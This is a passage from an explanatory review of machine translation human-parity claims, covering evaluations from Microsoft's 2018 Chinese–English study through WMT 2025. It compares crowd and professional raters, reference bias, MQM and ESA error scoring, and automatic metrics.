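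A rater who sees only the second English sentence has no reason to mark it down, because it is grammatical and a city could plausibly hold a Python festival. A rater who also sees the Chinese sentence can catch the mistake, but only by reading the name carefully and knowing what it means. A rater who sees both English sentences can tell that something is wrong without knowing any Chinese, because the festival's name changes from one sentence to the next. In the earlier model, this means context raises the share of errors noticed (d) without any change in the rater's skill.

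Even with the English context, a rater would need the Chinese source to notice another error in the same sentence. Combo-6 dated the festival "12 to 14 July", but the Chinese gives the days without a month. The human translator wrote "from 12th to the 14th".

Other articles had similar problems. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk found a six-sentence story about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". Combo-6 called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". In a story about Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter, Combo-6 wrote "his family" and then "their parents". The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep a name or a person's sex consistent from one sentence to the next. The human translator had the whole article, so showing raters random isolated sentences hid one of the main advantages of the human version.

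### Counting the errors

The joint paper also includes a direct count of errors. One of its authors, who is bilingual in Chinese and English, checked 150 sentences in context without knowing which translation came from the machine. The table gives the number of sentences with at least one error of each type.

| Error type | Human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 118 |
| Incorrect word | 51 | 85 |
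| Missing word | 37 | 56 |
| Name of a person, place or event | 16 | 30 |
| Word order | 1 | 17 |

The difference in the total was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.001). The count supports the preference for the human translation, but even the professional translation had an error in 54% of sentences, compared with 79% for the machine translation.

In a preliminary count for Combo-6, using 500 sentences and similar categories, Hassan and colleagues found missing words in 5.5% of sentences, wrong names in 4.4% and word-order errors in 0.9%. The joint paper's figures are 37%, 20% and 11%. Part of the gap must come from the samples, since Microsoft's included the easier translated Chinese, and from the use of context in the later count. But the size of the gap suggests that the two teams also had very different ideas of what counts as an error. One person produced the joint paper's figures,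 so the contrast between human and machine translation is more informative than the absolute numbers.

Läubli and colleagues ordered a second professional translation from an agency that had a native English speaker revise the text heavily. This version had missing words in 69 sentences, more than Combo-6. Professionals who compared whole articles preferred its English to Combo-6's by 61% to 18%, but they preferred it on adequacy by only 50% to 41%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A reviser who edits the English too freely can lose enough of the meaning that the human translation only ties with a machine's.

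### How much of the tie came from the raters

Translated source texts have the clearest effect on Microsoft's result, because the crowd workers themselves scored the human translations higher when the source was originally written in Chinese and the machine translations higher when it had been translated into Chinese. The evidence for an effect of context is the next strongest, since professional translators doing an otherwise identical task reached different verdicts when they were shown the context.

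The evidence that the raters were at fault is weaker. When Graham and colleagues later repeated the evaluation using only text originally written in Chinese, Mechanical Turk workers rated the human translation significantly higher, by 3.8 points. Microsoft's crowd workers had given it a similar lead, 2.8 points, on the originally Chinese text in their much smaller set of sentences.

Only half of the repeat's 13,214 ratings came from workers who passed the quality checks. Combo-6 tied with the corrected Google Translate output, at 76.5 to 76.6. Graham and colleagues do not count this as human parity, because the corrected output was still largely machine-generated.

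In this case, raters therefore did not need professional skill to see that the human translations were better, and having it was not enough. Screened crowd workers saw the difference when they had original texts, context and enough sentences, while professional translators missed it when they judged the adequacy of isolated sentences.

Raters' skill may still affect how large the human lead appears. The lead was nearly three times as large in the translators' rankings as in the researchers', as one would expect if non-experts miss subtle errors. Measuring the effect properly would require many professionals and many crowd workers to judge the same translations by the same method, which none of the re-examinations did. At most, they show that the Microsoft crowd workers' lack of expertise could have made a real lead look smaller, in a test whose other flaws already favoured the machine.

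Läubli and colleagues give more weight to the raters than this evidence supports. They made professional translators the first of their five recommendations for testing a claim of parity:

1. Use professional translators as raters.
2. Have them evaluate whole documents instead of isolated sentences.
3. Assess fluency as well as adequacy.
4. Do not edit the human reference translations heavily for fluency.
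5. Use source texts that were originally written in the source language.

They acknowledge that their experiments had few raters and covered only news translation from Chinese to English. They also acknowledge the cost of the first two recommendations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had paid each translator an average of $188.75 to rate 55 articles and 120 sentences.

In 2019 WMT switched to original source texts and gave raters access to the surrounding document. It did not switch to professional translators.

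## The WMT claims of 2018 and 2019

WMT normally compares machine systems with one another. In 2018, its organisers also entered a human translation for one language pair, English to Czech, and a machine outscored it. In 2019, they reported results for human translations in nine pairs, and machines tied with or beat the human translation in three.

### The Czech trial of 2018

Seventeen raters in the trial scored Czech translations by direct assessment, seeing one translation at a time with its English source sentence. Because they judged translations against the English rather than against the human reference translation, the reference could be scored like any other entry.

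| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| CUNI-Transformer | 84.4 |
| University of Edinburgh | 79.8 |
| Human reference | 78.6 |
| Best of three online services | 68.1 |

CUNI-Transformer, from Charles University in Prague, scored significantly higher than the human reference translation. The Edinburgh system scored on par with the reference.

WMT's organisers advised readers against drawing either conclusion. The raters had seen isolated sentences, and half of the English text was a translation from Czech. Each entry had about 429 ratings, although the organisers recommended 1,500. Some raters had reported badly formed sentences in the human reference, which would lower the human score without affecting the machines' scores. The organisers also said that they had not considered whether the raters were trained in translation, and that untrained people might overlook subtle differences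 in verb forms.

Läubli and colleagues classify these raters as non-experts. They also quote the organisers' view that "an update of WMT evaluation style will be needed" for languages with plenty of training data.

### A second test of the Czech system

The system's developers, Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, examined the result in *Transforming machine translation* (2020). They first split WMT's scores by the original language of the text. The system still scored higher than the reference translation on sentences originally written in English, so translated source texts did not explain its higher score.

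They then recruited new raters, all native Czech speakers, to compare translations of 53 articles originally written in English. Six were professional translators with at least eight years of experience, and seven were non-professionals with excellent English. The raters saw the human and machine translations side by side without knowing which was which, and they could read the whole English article. They scored up to ten consecutive sentences per article from 0 to 10 for adequacy, fluency and overall quality. One non-professional failed a check with scrambled sentences, which left six raters in each group.

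| Raters | Quality | Machine better | Human better | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals | adequacy | 52% | 26% | yes |
| Professionals | adequacy | 49% | 33% | yes |
| Non-professionals | fluency | 26% | 48% | yes |
| Professionals | fluency | 23% | 64% | yes |
| Non-professionals | overall | 41% | 38% | no |
| Professionals | overall | 32% | 56% | yes |

Professional translators thus confirmed a superhuman result for adequacy, even when they had the context that WMT's raters had lacked. For overall quality, however, the professionals clearly preferred the human translation, while the non-professionals' scores would count as parity.

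The machine's weakness here was its style, whereas in the earlier model smooth machine prose hides errors of meaning from unskilled raters. The non-professionals noticed the weakness, but they saw a smaller gap in fluency than the professionals did. Popel and colleagues estimated how much each quality contributed to the overall score and found that professionals gave fluency more weight. Three specialists in translation theory, recruited as an extra group, showed the same pattern. Giving fluency less weight is not a mistake, since someone reading the news may care more about the facts than the prose. The professionals and non-professionals therefore disagreed both about what makes a translation good and about how many faults it had.

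Three professionals and three non-professionals also marked the errors in 405 sentences. The machine added, omitted or changed meaning less often than the human translators and made fewer grammar and spelling errors. The humans handled ambiguous words better. The raters found errors caused by missing context in 11.7% of the machine's sentences and 5.2% of the human ones.

The 2018 human translation came from an agency, and added or missing information caused many of its adequacy errors. In 2019 WMT told its translation company not to add or remove anything. The human Czech translation then beat every system, scoring 91.2 against 86.9 for the Charles University system from 2018. It also won when the organisers went back to showing isolated sentences, so missing context alone is unlikely to explain the 2018 result. A weaker human translation in 2018 is a more likely explanation, though the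 two contests also used different articles.

In another experiment, Popel and colleagues showed 15 people 100 isolated sentences each and asked whether a person or a machine had translated them. Nine could not reliably tell the Charles University system from the human translators. These were three of the five professional translators, three of the six machine translation researchers and three of the four other participants. When the machine translations came from Google Translate instead, 15 of 16 people could tell the difference. The groups are tiny, but professional skill did not guarantee that raters could recognise the machine from single sentences.

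The developers had a stake in their own system's result, but they hid the origin of each translation from the raters. The adequacy result is also hard to attribute to lenient raters, because the professionals agreed with it.

### The three claims of 2019

Facebook had the top system in all three language pairs where WMT reported parity or better in 2019. The table gives that system's average score, with its standardized score in brackets.

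| Direction | Human | Facebook | WMT's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 90.3 (0.240) | 90.3 (0.347) | superhuman |
| English to Russian | 89.5 (0.536) | 88.5 (0.506) | parity |
| German to English | 79.0 (0.027) | 81.6 (0.146) | parity |

The superhuman result for English to German depends on the standardized scores. In the unadjusted averages, Facebook's system only tied with the human translation, and two Microsoft systems scored higher than both, at 93.0 and 92.6. The organisers mentioned this discrepancy and warned against overinterpreting any of the parity results. In the other six pairs, the human translation beat every machine.

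Crowd workers supplied 487,674 of that year's judgments, and researchers supplied 242,424. Only 224,046 of the crowd workers' judgments came from people who passed the quality checks, so the two groups contributed about equally to the usable data.

WMT's counts for each rating platform show that crowd workers rated only translations into English, while researchers rated all the translations out of English. Crowd workers' ratings therefore produced only one of the three results, German to English. The other two came from researchers, mostly members of the teams that had entered the contest.

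### Toral's test with translators and non-translators

Toral re-examined all three claims because he saw three weaknesses in WMT's method. Raters still had limited context, were not translators, and, for German to English, compared each entry with a reference translation.

He used the first 20 articles of each test set, which contained 302 sentences for the two directions out of English and 317 for German to English. Fourteen people compared the human translation with Facebook's, side by side. For each sentence, they saw the source sentences immediately before and after it and could open the whole article. The non-translators among them were native speakers of the target language with an advanced command of the source language.

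| Direction | Raters | Preferred machine | Preferred human | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2 translators | 34.9% | 36.9% | no |
| English to German | 3 non-translators | 42.3% | 36.7% | no |
| English to Russian | 4 translators | 34.4% | 42.3% | yes |
| English to Russian | 2 non-translators | 35.8% | 45.5% | yes |
| German to English | 2 translators | 34% and 35% | 46% and 57% | yes |
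| German to English | 1 non-translator | 66% | 19% | yes |

For English to German, the machine was no longer significantly better, but the human translation was not significantly better either. All three non-translators slightly preferred the machine, and their combined preference was close to significant (p = 0.06). The two translators were split. Excluding ties, one chose the human translation 54.7% of the time, and the other chose the machine 51.5% of the time. The two groups may not differ, since a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if every verdict were independent.

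The parity result for this pair is also weak because the sample was small. The translators gave 432 verdicts that were not ties, well short of the roughly 780 needed to detect a 55–45 preference reliably. Graham and colleagues had already criticised the retests of Microsoft's system for ignoring statistical power, using few raters who often disagreed, and returning to side-by-side ranking, which WMT had abandoned. Much of this applies to Toral's test too, and he acknowledges that it had few sentences and raters. Low power is a reason to doubt the tie, but it does not account for the significant human leads in the other two pairs.

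For English to Russian, both groups preferred the human translation, the non-translators by a slightly wider margin, so a lack of translation skill does not explain why WMT's raters had found a tie. WMT's raters had scored the human translation one point higher on average, which may have reflected a small real lead. Toral's raters were perhaps more able to detect it because they compared the translations directly and could read ahead in the article, whereas WMT's raters scored one translation at a time and could not see the sentences that followed.

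German to English is the only language pair in which translators and non-translators reached significant results in opposite directions. But this contrast depends on one non-translator, and WMT's method had another problem in this pair.

### How a reference can penalise a better translation

WMT used two human translations of the German articles. It entered one in the competition alongside the machine translations. Raters saw the other, instead of the German source, next to each entry and judged whether the entry conveyed the same meaning.

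If the reference translation gets a phrase wrong and the competing human translation gets it right, a rater who sees only the two English versions will notice a difference in meaning and mark down the correct one. A machine translation with the same mistake as the reference will not be marked down for it. Even when both versions are correct, a rater may score an entry lower because its wording or sentence structure differs from the reference. Researchers call this reference bias.

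The competing human translation was particularly exposed to this because the machine's wording was much closer to the reference translation, as the earlier BLEU scores showed.

Toral's two translators compared the competing translation directly with the reference translation, and both preferred the competing one, by 49% to 35% and by 56% to 37%. Its differences from the reference were therefore not a sign of lower quality, and WMT had scored the better translation by comparing it with a worse one. In the official results, the better translation ranked only 11th of 17 entries, though the organisers counted it as tied with many of the systems above it.

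This is good circumstantial evidence of reference bias, but Toral did not test for it directly by having the same raters score the entries with and without the reference translation. He cites two earlier studies that found such a bias and one that did not.

The non-translator worked from the German source, as the translators did, but still preferred the machine to both human translations, and preferred the reference translation to the competing one by 40% to 30%. A preference for more literal English could explain this ranking, and so could difficulty in judging the German. If many of WMT's crowd workers had similar tastes, the competing translation might have scored badly even without reference bias. One person's judgments are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

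In the earlier comparison, the translators rated the benchmark human translation no better than the machine translation. The claim of parity for German to English therefore holds against that benchmark but not against another professional human translation.

### Comparing individual sentences

An average can hide occasional serious failures. *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* (Graham, Federmann and colleagues, 2020) looked for them in 540 text segments, mostly single sentences, for each of the three language pairs. Bilingual crowd workers scored the human translation and Facebook's against the source, without a reference translation that could bias them. Each translation received at least 15 ratings, and the final analysis used 87,211 ratings. The table counts the segments where one translation averaged below 50 out of 100 and the other averaged above 50.

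| Direction | Only the machine scored below 50 | Only the human scored below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 12 | 0 |
| English to German | 2 | 3 |
| German to English | 7 | 6 |

The Russian result agrees with Toral's. In its worst failures, the machine wrote that migrant children had been "delayed" instead of detained, and that an unknown person from Capitol Hill was on top of a hill. The raters caught these errors even though they were non-experts. The official tie hid a few sentences that the machine, but not the human translator, got badly wrong.

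Failures in the two German pairs were rare and evenly divided between machine and human. In one, the machine translated a "trough" in a weather forecast with the German word for a feeding trough. In another, the human translator used an overly literal German term for broadcast networks. For German to English, Graham and colleagues say the human translations were made by whoever produced WMT's standard references. If they mean the references themselves, their result also fits the near-tie that Toral's translators found.

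But some of the scores are hard to accept. One German sentence was about Elon Musk's plan to remove Tesla from the "Börse". The machine translation used "stock market" and averaged 96.0, while the human translation was almost identical but used "stock exchange" and averaged 7.3. Graham and colleagues suggest that raters objected to the choice of term, but "stock exchange" is a standard translation of "Börse", and readers would understand both versions the same way.

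In another sentence, the machine kept the name of the ÖAMTC, an Austrian motoring club with its own rescue helicopters, and scored 42.7. The human translator left the name out and scored 84.5, although the raters were supposed to judge how fully the translation conveyed the meaning. These scores suggest that even 15 or more ratings of a sentence can share the same mistake. The counts for the German pairs are therefore only a rough guide to which side made more serious mistakes.

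### Which claims held up

| Original claim | Result of the later tests | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, English to Czech: superhuman | held for adequacy, not for overall quality | professionals found the human translation much more fluent |
| 2019, English to German: superhuman | reduced to parity | neither group of raters had a significant preference |
| 2019, English to Russian: parity | rejected | both groups preferred the human translation |
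| 2019, German to English: parity | rejected against the better human translation only | translators preferred a version that WMT's yardstick may have penalised |

Professional skill made the clearest difference in the Czech test, which had six people in each group. Non-professionals rated the human and machine translations as tied in overall quality, while professionals preferred the human translations because of their fluency. The professionals still rated the machine higher on adequacy. The German-to-English results better fit the idea that non-experts miss a human lead, but they are based on far less data. For English to Russian, non-experts detected the human lead as well as the translators did.

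The quality of the human translation mattered at least as much. Toral suggests that parity for English to German may have held only because the human translation was not as good as it could have been. He compares the problem with chess, where the computer Deep Blue had to beat the world champion, not an average professional. Translation has no agreed champion, so anyone claiming parity needs to specify which translators the machine has matched, and how much time and money they had.

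## The 2020 WMT systems scored again by professional translators

Later tests of Microsoft's 2018 system could not show how much the raters' skill mattered, because no team had professionals and crowd workers judge the same translations by the same method. Freitag and colleagues at Google made that comparison with translations from WMT's 2020 contest. For two language pairs, crowd workers and professional translators scored the same human and machine translations on a scale from 0 to 6. A second group of professionals then marked the individual errors. The 2020 systems are long out of date, so the scores are now useful mainly as evidence about raters.

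### WMT's official results

In 2020, WMT entered at least one human translation in 15 language directions. *Findings of the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT20)* (Barrault, Biesialska and colleagues, 2020) gives the official rankings. The human translation's rank varied with who the raters were and what they could see.

| Raters | Text shown | Directions | Human translation came first |
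|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly researchers and translators | source text, whole article | 8 | 8 times |
| Translators | source text, isolated sentences | 4 | never |
| Crowd workers | reference translation, sentences in order | 3 | never |

These results do not isolate the effect of the raters. Crowd workers rated only translations into English, and only against a reference translation. The four test sets with isolated sentences also mixed original text with translated text. Still, even with translators as raters, at least three machines scored higher than the human translation on each of those four test sets. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had likewise found that professionals who judged the meaning of isolated sentences did not rate the human translations higher than the machine translations.

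The human translation did worst in the Chinese-to-English task, where it ranked 12th of 17 entries and nine machine systems scored significantly higher. Under Toral's definition, all nine would count as superhuman. Reference bias may have contributed, because the raters never saw the Chinese source. Only 178 of the 878 crowd workers reliably marked down damaged translations, and WMT discarded the ratings of the rest.

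For English to German, WMT entered three human translations, which came first, fourth and tenth out of 17. The one in tenth place had been deliberately reworded by linguists. Barrault and colleagues warned that, because translators vary so much, a machine that ties with one of them has not matched human performance in general.

### Two groups of raters on one scale

Freitag and colleagues chose ten translations for each language pair, including those of WMT's top machine translation systems. The English-to-German set had three human and seven machine translations of 1,418 segments (sentences or short paragraphs) from 130 articles. The Chinese-to-English set had two human and eight machine translations of 2,000 segments from 155 articles.

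Raters saw each source segment next to its translation and could scroll through the whole article. On Freitag and colleagues' scale, 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar, 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning and had few grammar mistakes, 2 meant significant parts of the meaning were missing, and 0 meant nonsense.

Six professional translators per language pair gave three ratings for every segment. The crowd workers, 276 for English to German and 70 for Chinese to English, had first taken a proficiency test. They also gave three ratings per segment for English to German, but only one for Chinese to English. All raters were native speakers of the target language.

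| Direction | Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| | Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 |
| | VolcTrans (professionals' top machine) | 5.04 | 4.03 |
| | THUNLP (crowd's top machine) | 5.11 | 3.98 |
| | Online-B (lowest score) | 4.83 | 3.89 |
| English to German | Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| | Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| | Human A, reworded | 5.04 | 4.32 |
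| | Tohoku (top machine for both groups) | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| | Online-A (lowest score) | 4.85 | 3.32 |

For Chinese-to-English translation, the crowd workers ranked a machine first, 0.02 and 0.08 points ahead of the two human translations. The professional translators ranked both human translations above every machine, by at least 0.26 points.

From English to German, the crowd workers and the professionals both rated the same two human translations highest, but the crowd workers gave them a much smaller lead. They put the best machine 0.09 points behind the second human translation, compared with 0.95 points for the professionals. The crowd workers' ten averages also covered a smaller range, 0.46 points compared with 1.84.

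In the 2017 study by Castilho and colleagues, crowd workers also scored machine translations more generously than professionals did, but that comparison included no human translations. The 2020 data show whether crowd workers are equally generous to human and machine translations. The next table gives the average scores, excluding the reworded translation.

| Direction | Translations | Crowd workers | Professionals | Difference |
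|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | two human | 5.26 | 5.03 | 0.23 |
| | seven machine | 5.00 | 3.68 | 1.32 |
| Chinese to English | two human | 5.06 | 4.32 | 0.74 |
| | eight machine | 5.01 | 3.98 | 1.03 |

The crowd workers scored all the translations higher than the professionals did, but the difference was larger for machine translations than for human ones. This reduced the human lead by about 1.1 points in German and about 0.3 points in English, where the lead was smaller.

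A habit of using only the top of the scale would not fully explain why the crowd missed the difference between human and machine translations, since it should also shrink the differences between machines. From Chinese to English, the crowd's scores for the eight machines covered a wider range than the professionals' scores did, 0.28 points compared with 0.14.

Professional scoring changed the rankings much more for Chinese to English than for English to German. For English to German, crowd workers and professionals put 42 of the 45 pairs of translations in the same order. For Chinese to English, they agreed on only 27 of the 44 pairs that the professionals did not score equally, and about 22 would be expected by chance. The human lead in German was so large that crowd workers could miss most of it and still get the order nearly right.

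### Other explanations for the crowd's scores

Having only one crowd rating per segment makes the Chinese-to-English averages less precise, but it is unlikely to explain why the crowd didn't rate the human translations higher. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1 point, then with 2,000 ratings per translation, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.03. A lead of 0.3 points, like the one the professionals saw, would be about ten times as large. The crowd's 0.02-point preference for THUNLP over the first human translation could easily be due to chance, so the result is better described as a tie than as a machine win.

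The crowd workers may also have known the source language less well than the translators did. Freitag and colleagues describe the crowd's entry test only as a proficiency test. If so, part of the effect would come from reading ability and not from professional training. Six professionals per language pair is also a small group, although the separate group of six who marked errors ranked every human translation above every machine system too.

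WMT's own Chinese-to-English ranking is weaker evidence about raters because it also depended on the reference translation. Among the nine translations in both sets of scores, the human one ranked last with WMT's crowd and sixth with the crowd workers who could see the Chinese source. This suggests that the reference caused part of the low ranking, though the two crowds were different people using different scales. Even the crowd workers who could see the source ranked the human translation below five machine translations.

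### A correct translation in unusual words

The German translation that linguists made by rewording Human A offers a test of the suggestion that crowd workers prefer literal translations. On the 0-to-6 scale, the professionals scored it above every machine, but the crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machines.

The scores give only limited support to this idea. The crowd workers scored the reworded version 0.16 points below the original, and the professionals scored it 0.58 points below. In both groups, the loss was about a third of the full range of scores, so the crowd did not mark down the rewording unusually harshly. The reworded version fell behind two machines mainly because the crowd had given the original such a small lead.

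Researchers and hired translators, rather than crowd workers, produced the low WMT ranking, and the translators contributed about a third of the ratings. If a preference for literal translation caused that low rank, people with relevant training may also have that preference.

The rewording also introduced some real errors. When professionals marked errors, the reworded translation lost 1.41 points per segment, somewhat worse than the 0.91 lost by the original translation but better than the 2.02 lost by the best machine.

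### How MQM turns errors into a score

A score from 0 to 6 requires a rater to weigh everything right and wrong with a segment in one quick judgment. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) breaks this into smaller decisions. European research projects developed it between 2012 and 2018 as a general framework, and Freitag and colleagues adapted it to machine translation. Their raters, all professionals with MQM training, worked as follows:

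1. Read the segment in the context of the article, and highlight the words that contain an error. If the translation leaves something out, highlight the missing words in the source.
2. Choose the type of error. The main types are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and local conventions such as date formats, most of them with subtypes.
3. Choose the severity. A major error may mislead the reader or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but does not change the meaning. A neutral mark records a personal preference.
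4. Repeat for up to five errors. If there are more, mark the five worst. If the segment is too garbled to separate its errors, mark the whole of it as a "non-translation".

Each mark then carries a fixed number of penalty points, so a lower score is better.

| Mark | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
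| Neutral mark | 0 |

Minor punctuation errors count for so little because they are frequent and easy for software to fix. For example, some systems always used the wrong style of German quotation mark. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", is a major error and counts for the full 5 points.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A machine translates the German sentence "Der Stadtrat verschob am Dienstag die Abstimmung über das neue Krankenhaus." as "The city council cancelled on Tuesday the vote on the new hospital ." A rater might mark three errors.

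| Error | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cancelled" instead of "postponed" | accuracy: mistranslation | major | 5 |
| position of "on Tuesday" | style: awkward | minor | 1 |
| space before the full stop | fluency: punctuation | minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

A reader who knew no German could find only 1.1 of these 6.1 points. They could not tell from the English that the council had merely postponed the vote.

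If the other two raters gave the sentence 5.1 and 6.0 points, its final score would be the average of the three scores, about 5.7. The system's score is the average over all its segments. The raters did not know which system had produced a translation. Freitag and colleagues spread the articles over all 20 possible groups of three raters, so no single group could determine the result.

Freitag and colleagues gave major errors a weight of 5, whereas the standard MQM scheme uses 10. They tried a range of weights, drew 10,000 alternative test sets from their data for each, and checked how often the ranking stayed the same. Even with the weights they chose, the complete ranking of ten stayed the same in only 39% of the test sets for English to German and 28% for Chinese to English. Several machines scored so close together that small changes in the sample reversed their order. The team also favoured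 weights that reproduced the professionals' ranking on the 0-to-6 scale, so the agreement between the two methods is not entirely independent.

However, the human lead does not depend on the weights. If major and minor errors counted equally, the two Chinese-to-English human translations would have about 1.3 and 1.4 points per segment, and every machine would have at least 1.6. The English-to-German human translations would also stay ahead.

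Raters agreed with one another more often under MQM. Freitag and colleagues grouped the MQM scores into seven bands to match the seven points of the 0-to-6 scale, and measured average agreement of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. For professionals using the 0-to-6 scale, agreement was 0.30 and 0.17. Part of the improvement may depend on where the team drew the boundaries between bands, but the difference is large in both language pairs.

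### Which errors separated people from machines

The machine translations lost 2.9 times as many points as the two ordinary human translations from English to German, and 1.5 times as many from Chinese to English. The table gives the average points per segment for the most important types of error.

| Error type | English to German: human | English to German: machine | Chinese to English: human | Chinese to English: machine |
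|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.30 | 1.29 | 1.69 | 3.22 |
| Awkward style | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Grammar | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Unsuitable terminology | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Omission | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Addition | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| All errors | 0.83 | 2.41 | 3.53 | 5.33 |

Mistranslation accounts for 63% of the difference between people and machines in the first pair and 85% in the second. Mistranslations are also the errors that someone with weaker language skills is most likely to miss. Badly formatted names account for another 14% of the difference in Chinese-to-English translation.

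Human translators added words more often than the machines did, and they also left more out when translating from Chinese. Freitag and colleagues suggest that some of the additions made the text more fluent and were correct in context, even though nothing in the source segment matched them. If so, the human translators' MQM scores were slightly worse than they should have been.

Counting only minor errors would have hidden the human lead in Chinese-to-English translation. One of the two human translations received more penalty points for minor errors than any machine, at 0.82 per segment. It still came second overall because it received only 2.81 points for major errors, compared with at least 4.26 for every machine. A rater who noticed minor errors but missed serious changes of meaning would have ranked it last.

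The crowd workers probably overlooked or forgave other kinds of error as well as accuracy errors. If accuracy errors were not counted, about a third of the human lead in MQM points would remain for English to German and a little more than a quarter for Chinese to English. On the 0-to-6 scale, the crowd saw less than a fifth of the lead that the professionals saw in each language pair, though this scale is not directly comparable with MQM.

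The size of the human lead also varied by article. The English-to-German human translations scored around 1 point per segment on nearly every article. The machine translations scored close to this on some articles and much worse on others, and all the systems did badly on the same articles. A test made up of the easier articles could therefore have produced a tie even with expert raters.

### Automatic scores compared with human raters

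Freitag and colleagues also used the MQM scores to check the automatic scoring programs, or metrics, entered in WMT 2020. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. In rankings of machines only, almost every metric agreed with MQM better than WMT's human scores did. The metrics' average tau was 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English, so they put about 82% and 72% of pairs in the same order as the experts.

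This result reflects badly on the official human ratings, but it rests on only seven systems in one language pair and eight in the other. On average, neither correlation was statistically significant.

The metrics did much worse once the rankings included human translations. Their average tau fell to 0.12 and 0.16, which means they put only about 56% and 58% of pairs in the experts' order. BLEU had failed in the same way on the 2019 German articles. The 2020 metrics could help a developer choose between two machine translation systems, but they could not replace expert raters in a test of human parity.

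### What expert ratings cost and what they miss

On the 0-to-6 scale, professionals cost about as much as crowd workers, while MQM cost three times as much as either. Freitag and colleagues concluded that professionals using the simple scale were good enough for a contest like WMT, and that MQM was worth the extra cost when systems were close in quality. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) notes that WMT has since adopted MQM annotations.

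In the preprint of their paper, Freitag and colleagues estimated how many MQM ratings a reliable ranking needs. They resampled their data to simulate smaller studies and found how many ratings were needed for the expected tau with the full ranking to reach 0.9. This took 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English, where the machines' scores were much closer together. Showing only that people beat machines would probably take fewer, since most of the ratings are needed to separate nearly equal machines.

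The estimates assume one rating per segment and three consecutive segments from each article. For a fixed number of ratings, many short extracts gave more accurate rankings than a few long ones. Under this plan, a study would need 317 articles for English to German and 1,240 for Chinese to English, compared with the 130 and 155 in WMT's test sets.

According to the MQM guidelines that the team followed, ratings cost roughly $1 per segment for three raters, though this can vary widely. At that rate, the minimum would be about $320 per system for English to German and $1,240 for Chinese to English. Crowd ratings had cost Graham, Baldwin and colleagues about $40 per system.

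Professional translators miss errors too, so even the explicit error lists that Freitag and colleagues call a "platinum standard" can be incomplete. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to revise their own earlier MQM marks on news translations from WMT 2023. The translators deleted about a tenth of their marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. Their first pass had therefore caught only about 75% and 69%, respectively, of the errors they eventually marked.

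A second translator who reviewed the marks changed even more, deleting 25% and 21% of them and adding 59% and 55%. Some of these changes reflect differences of opinion. But Riley and colleagues found that revision brought the marks of two separate groups of translators into closer agreement, which suggests that it mostly corrected oversights.

Reviewers can also trust existing marks too much. Riley and colleagues added false major-error marks to words that none of the original raters had marked. The reviewers left 13% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, and one reviewer left 79% unchanged.

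Their figures combine human and machine translations, so it is unclear whether professionals miss a larger share of the errors in one than in the other. If they miss the same share in both, the human lead in 2020 was larger than the MQM scores indicate.

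## Translation by large language models, 2024 to 2026

Large language models have largely replaced the specialised translation systems behind the earlier parity claims. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". In WMT's 2025 contest, all but one of the outside teams used a language model.

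Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations in that 2025 contest reached the winning cluster in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included a human translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system, ranking first among machines, alone or tied, in 14 of the 16 pairs that people rated. By the official rankings, it was significantly better than the human translation in eight pairs, statistically tied with it in two and worse in five. Under Toral's definition, a general-purpose model was therefore superhuman in more than half of the 15 pairs.

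The strongest newer models still fail on many short texts that a competent translator gets right. The 2025 rankings also differ depending on who did the rating.

### How ESA works

WMT scored 14 of the 16 pairs with Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues introduced in 2024, and the other two with MQM. An ESA rater reads a segment, usually a paragraph of about 100 words, within its document. The rater highlights each error, marks it as minor or major, and then gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100.

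ESA combines parts of MQM and direct assessment. Raters highlight errors without having to name their type, then choose a score themselves rather than having a formula calculate it. Kocmi and colleagues expect these scores to be more robust than those from direct assessment because raters choose them just after highlighting the errors.

In the earlier invented example, a German sentence said that a city council had postponed a vote, but the machine translation said that the council had cancelled it. Under MQM, the translation's three errors add up to 6.1 penalty points. Under ESA, a rater would mark "cancelled" as a major error and the other two as minor, then give the sentence an overall score. One rater might give it 60 because it misleads the reader, and another might give it 80 because most of it is right. A rater who missed the mistranslation might give it 95. ESA requires raters to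 look for errors, but they can still miss those they lack the knowledge to recognise.

In 2025, two raters scored each segment, and a system's score was the average over all its segments. WMT then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems segment by segment, to decide which differences were significant.

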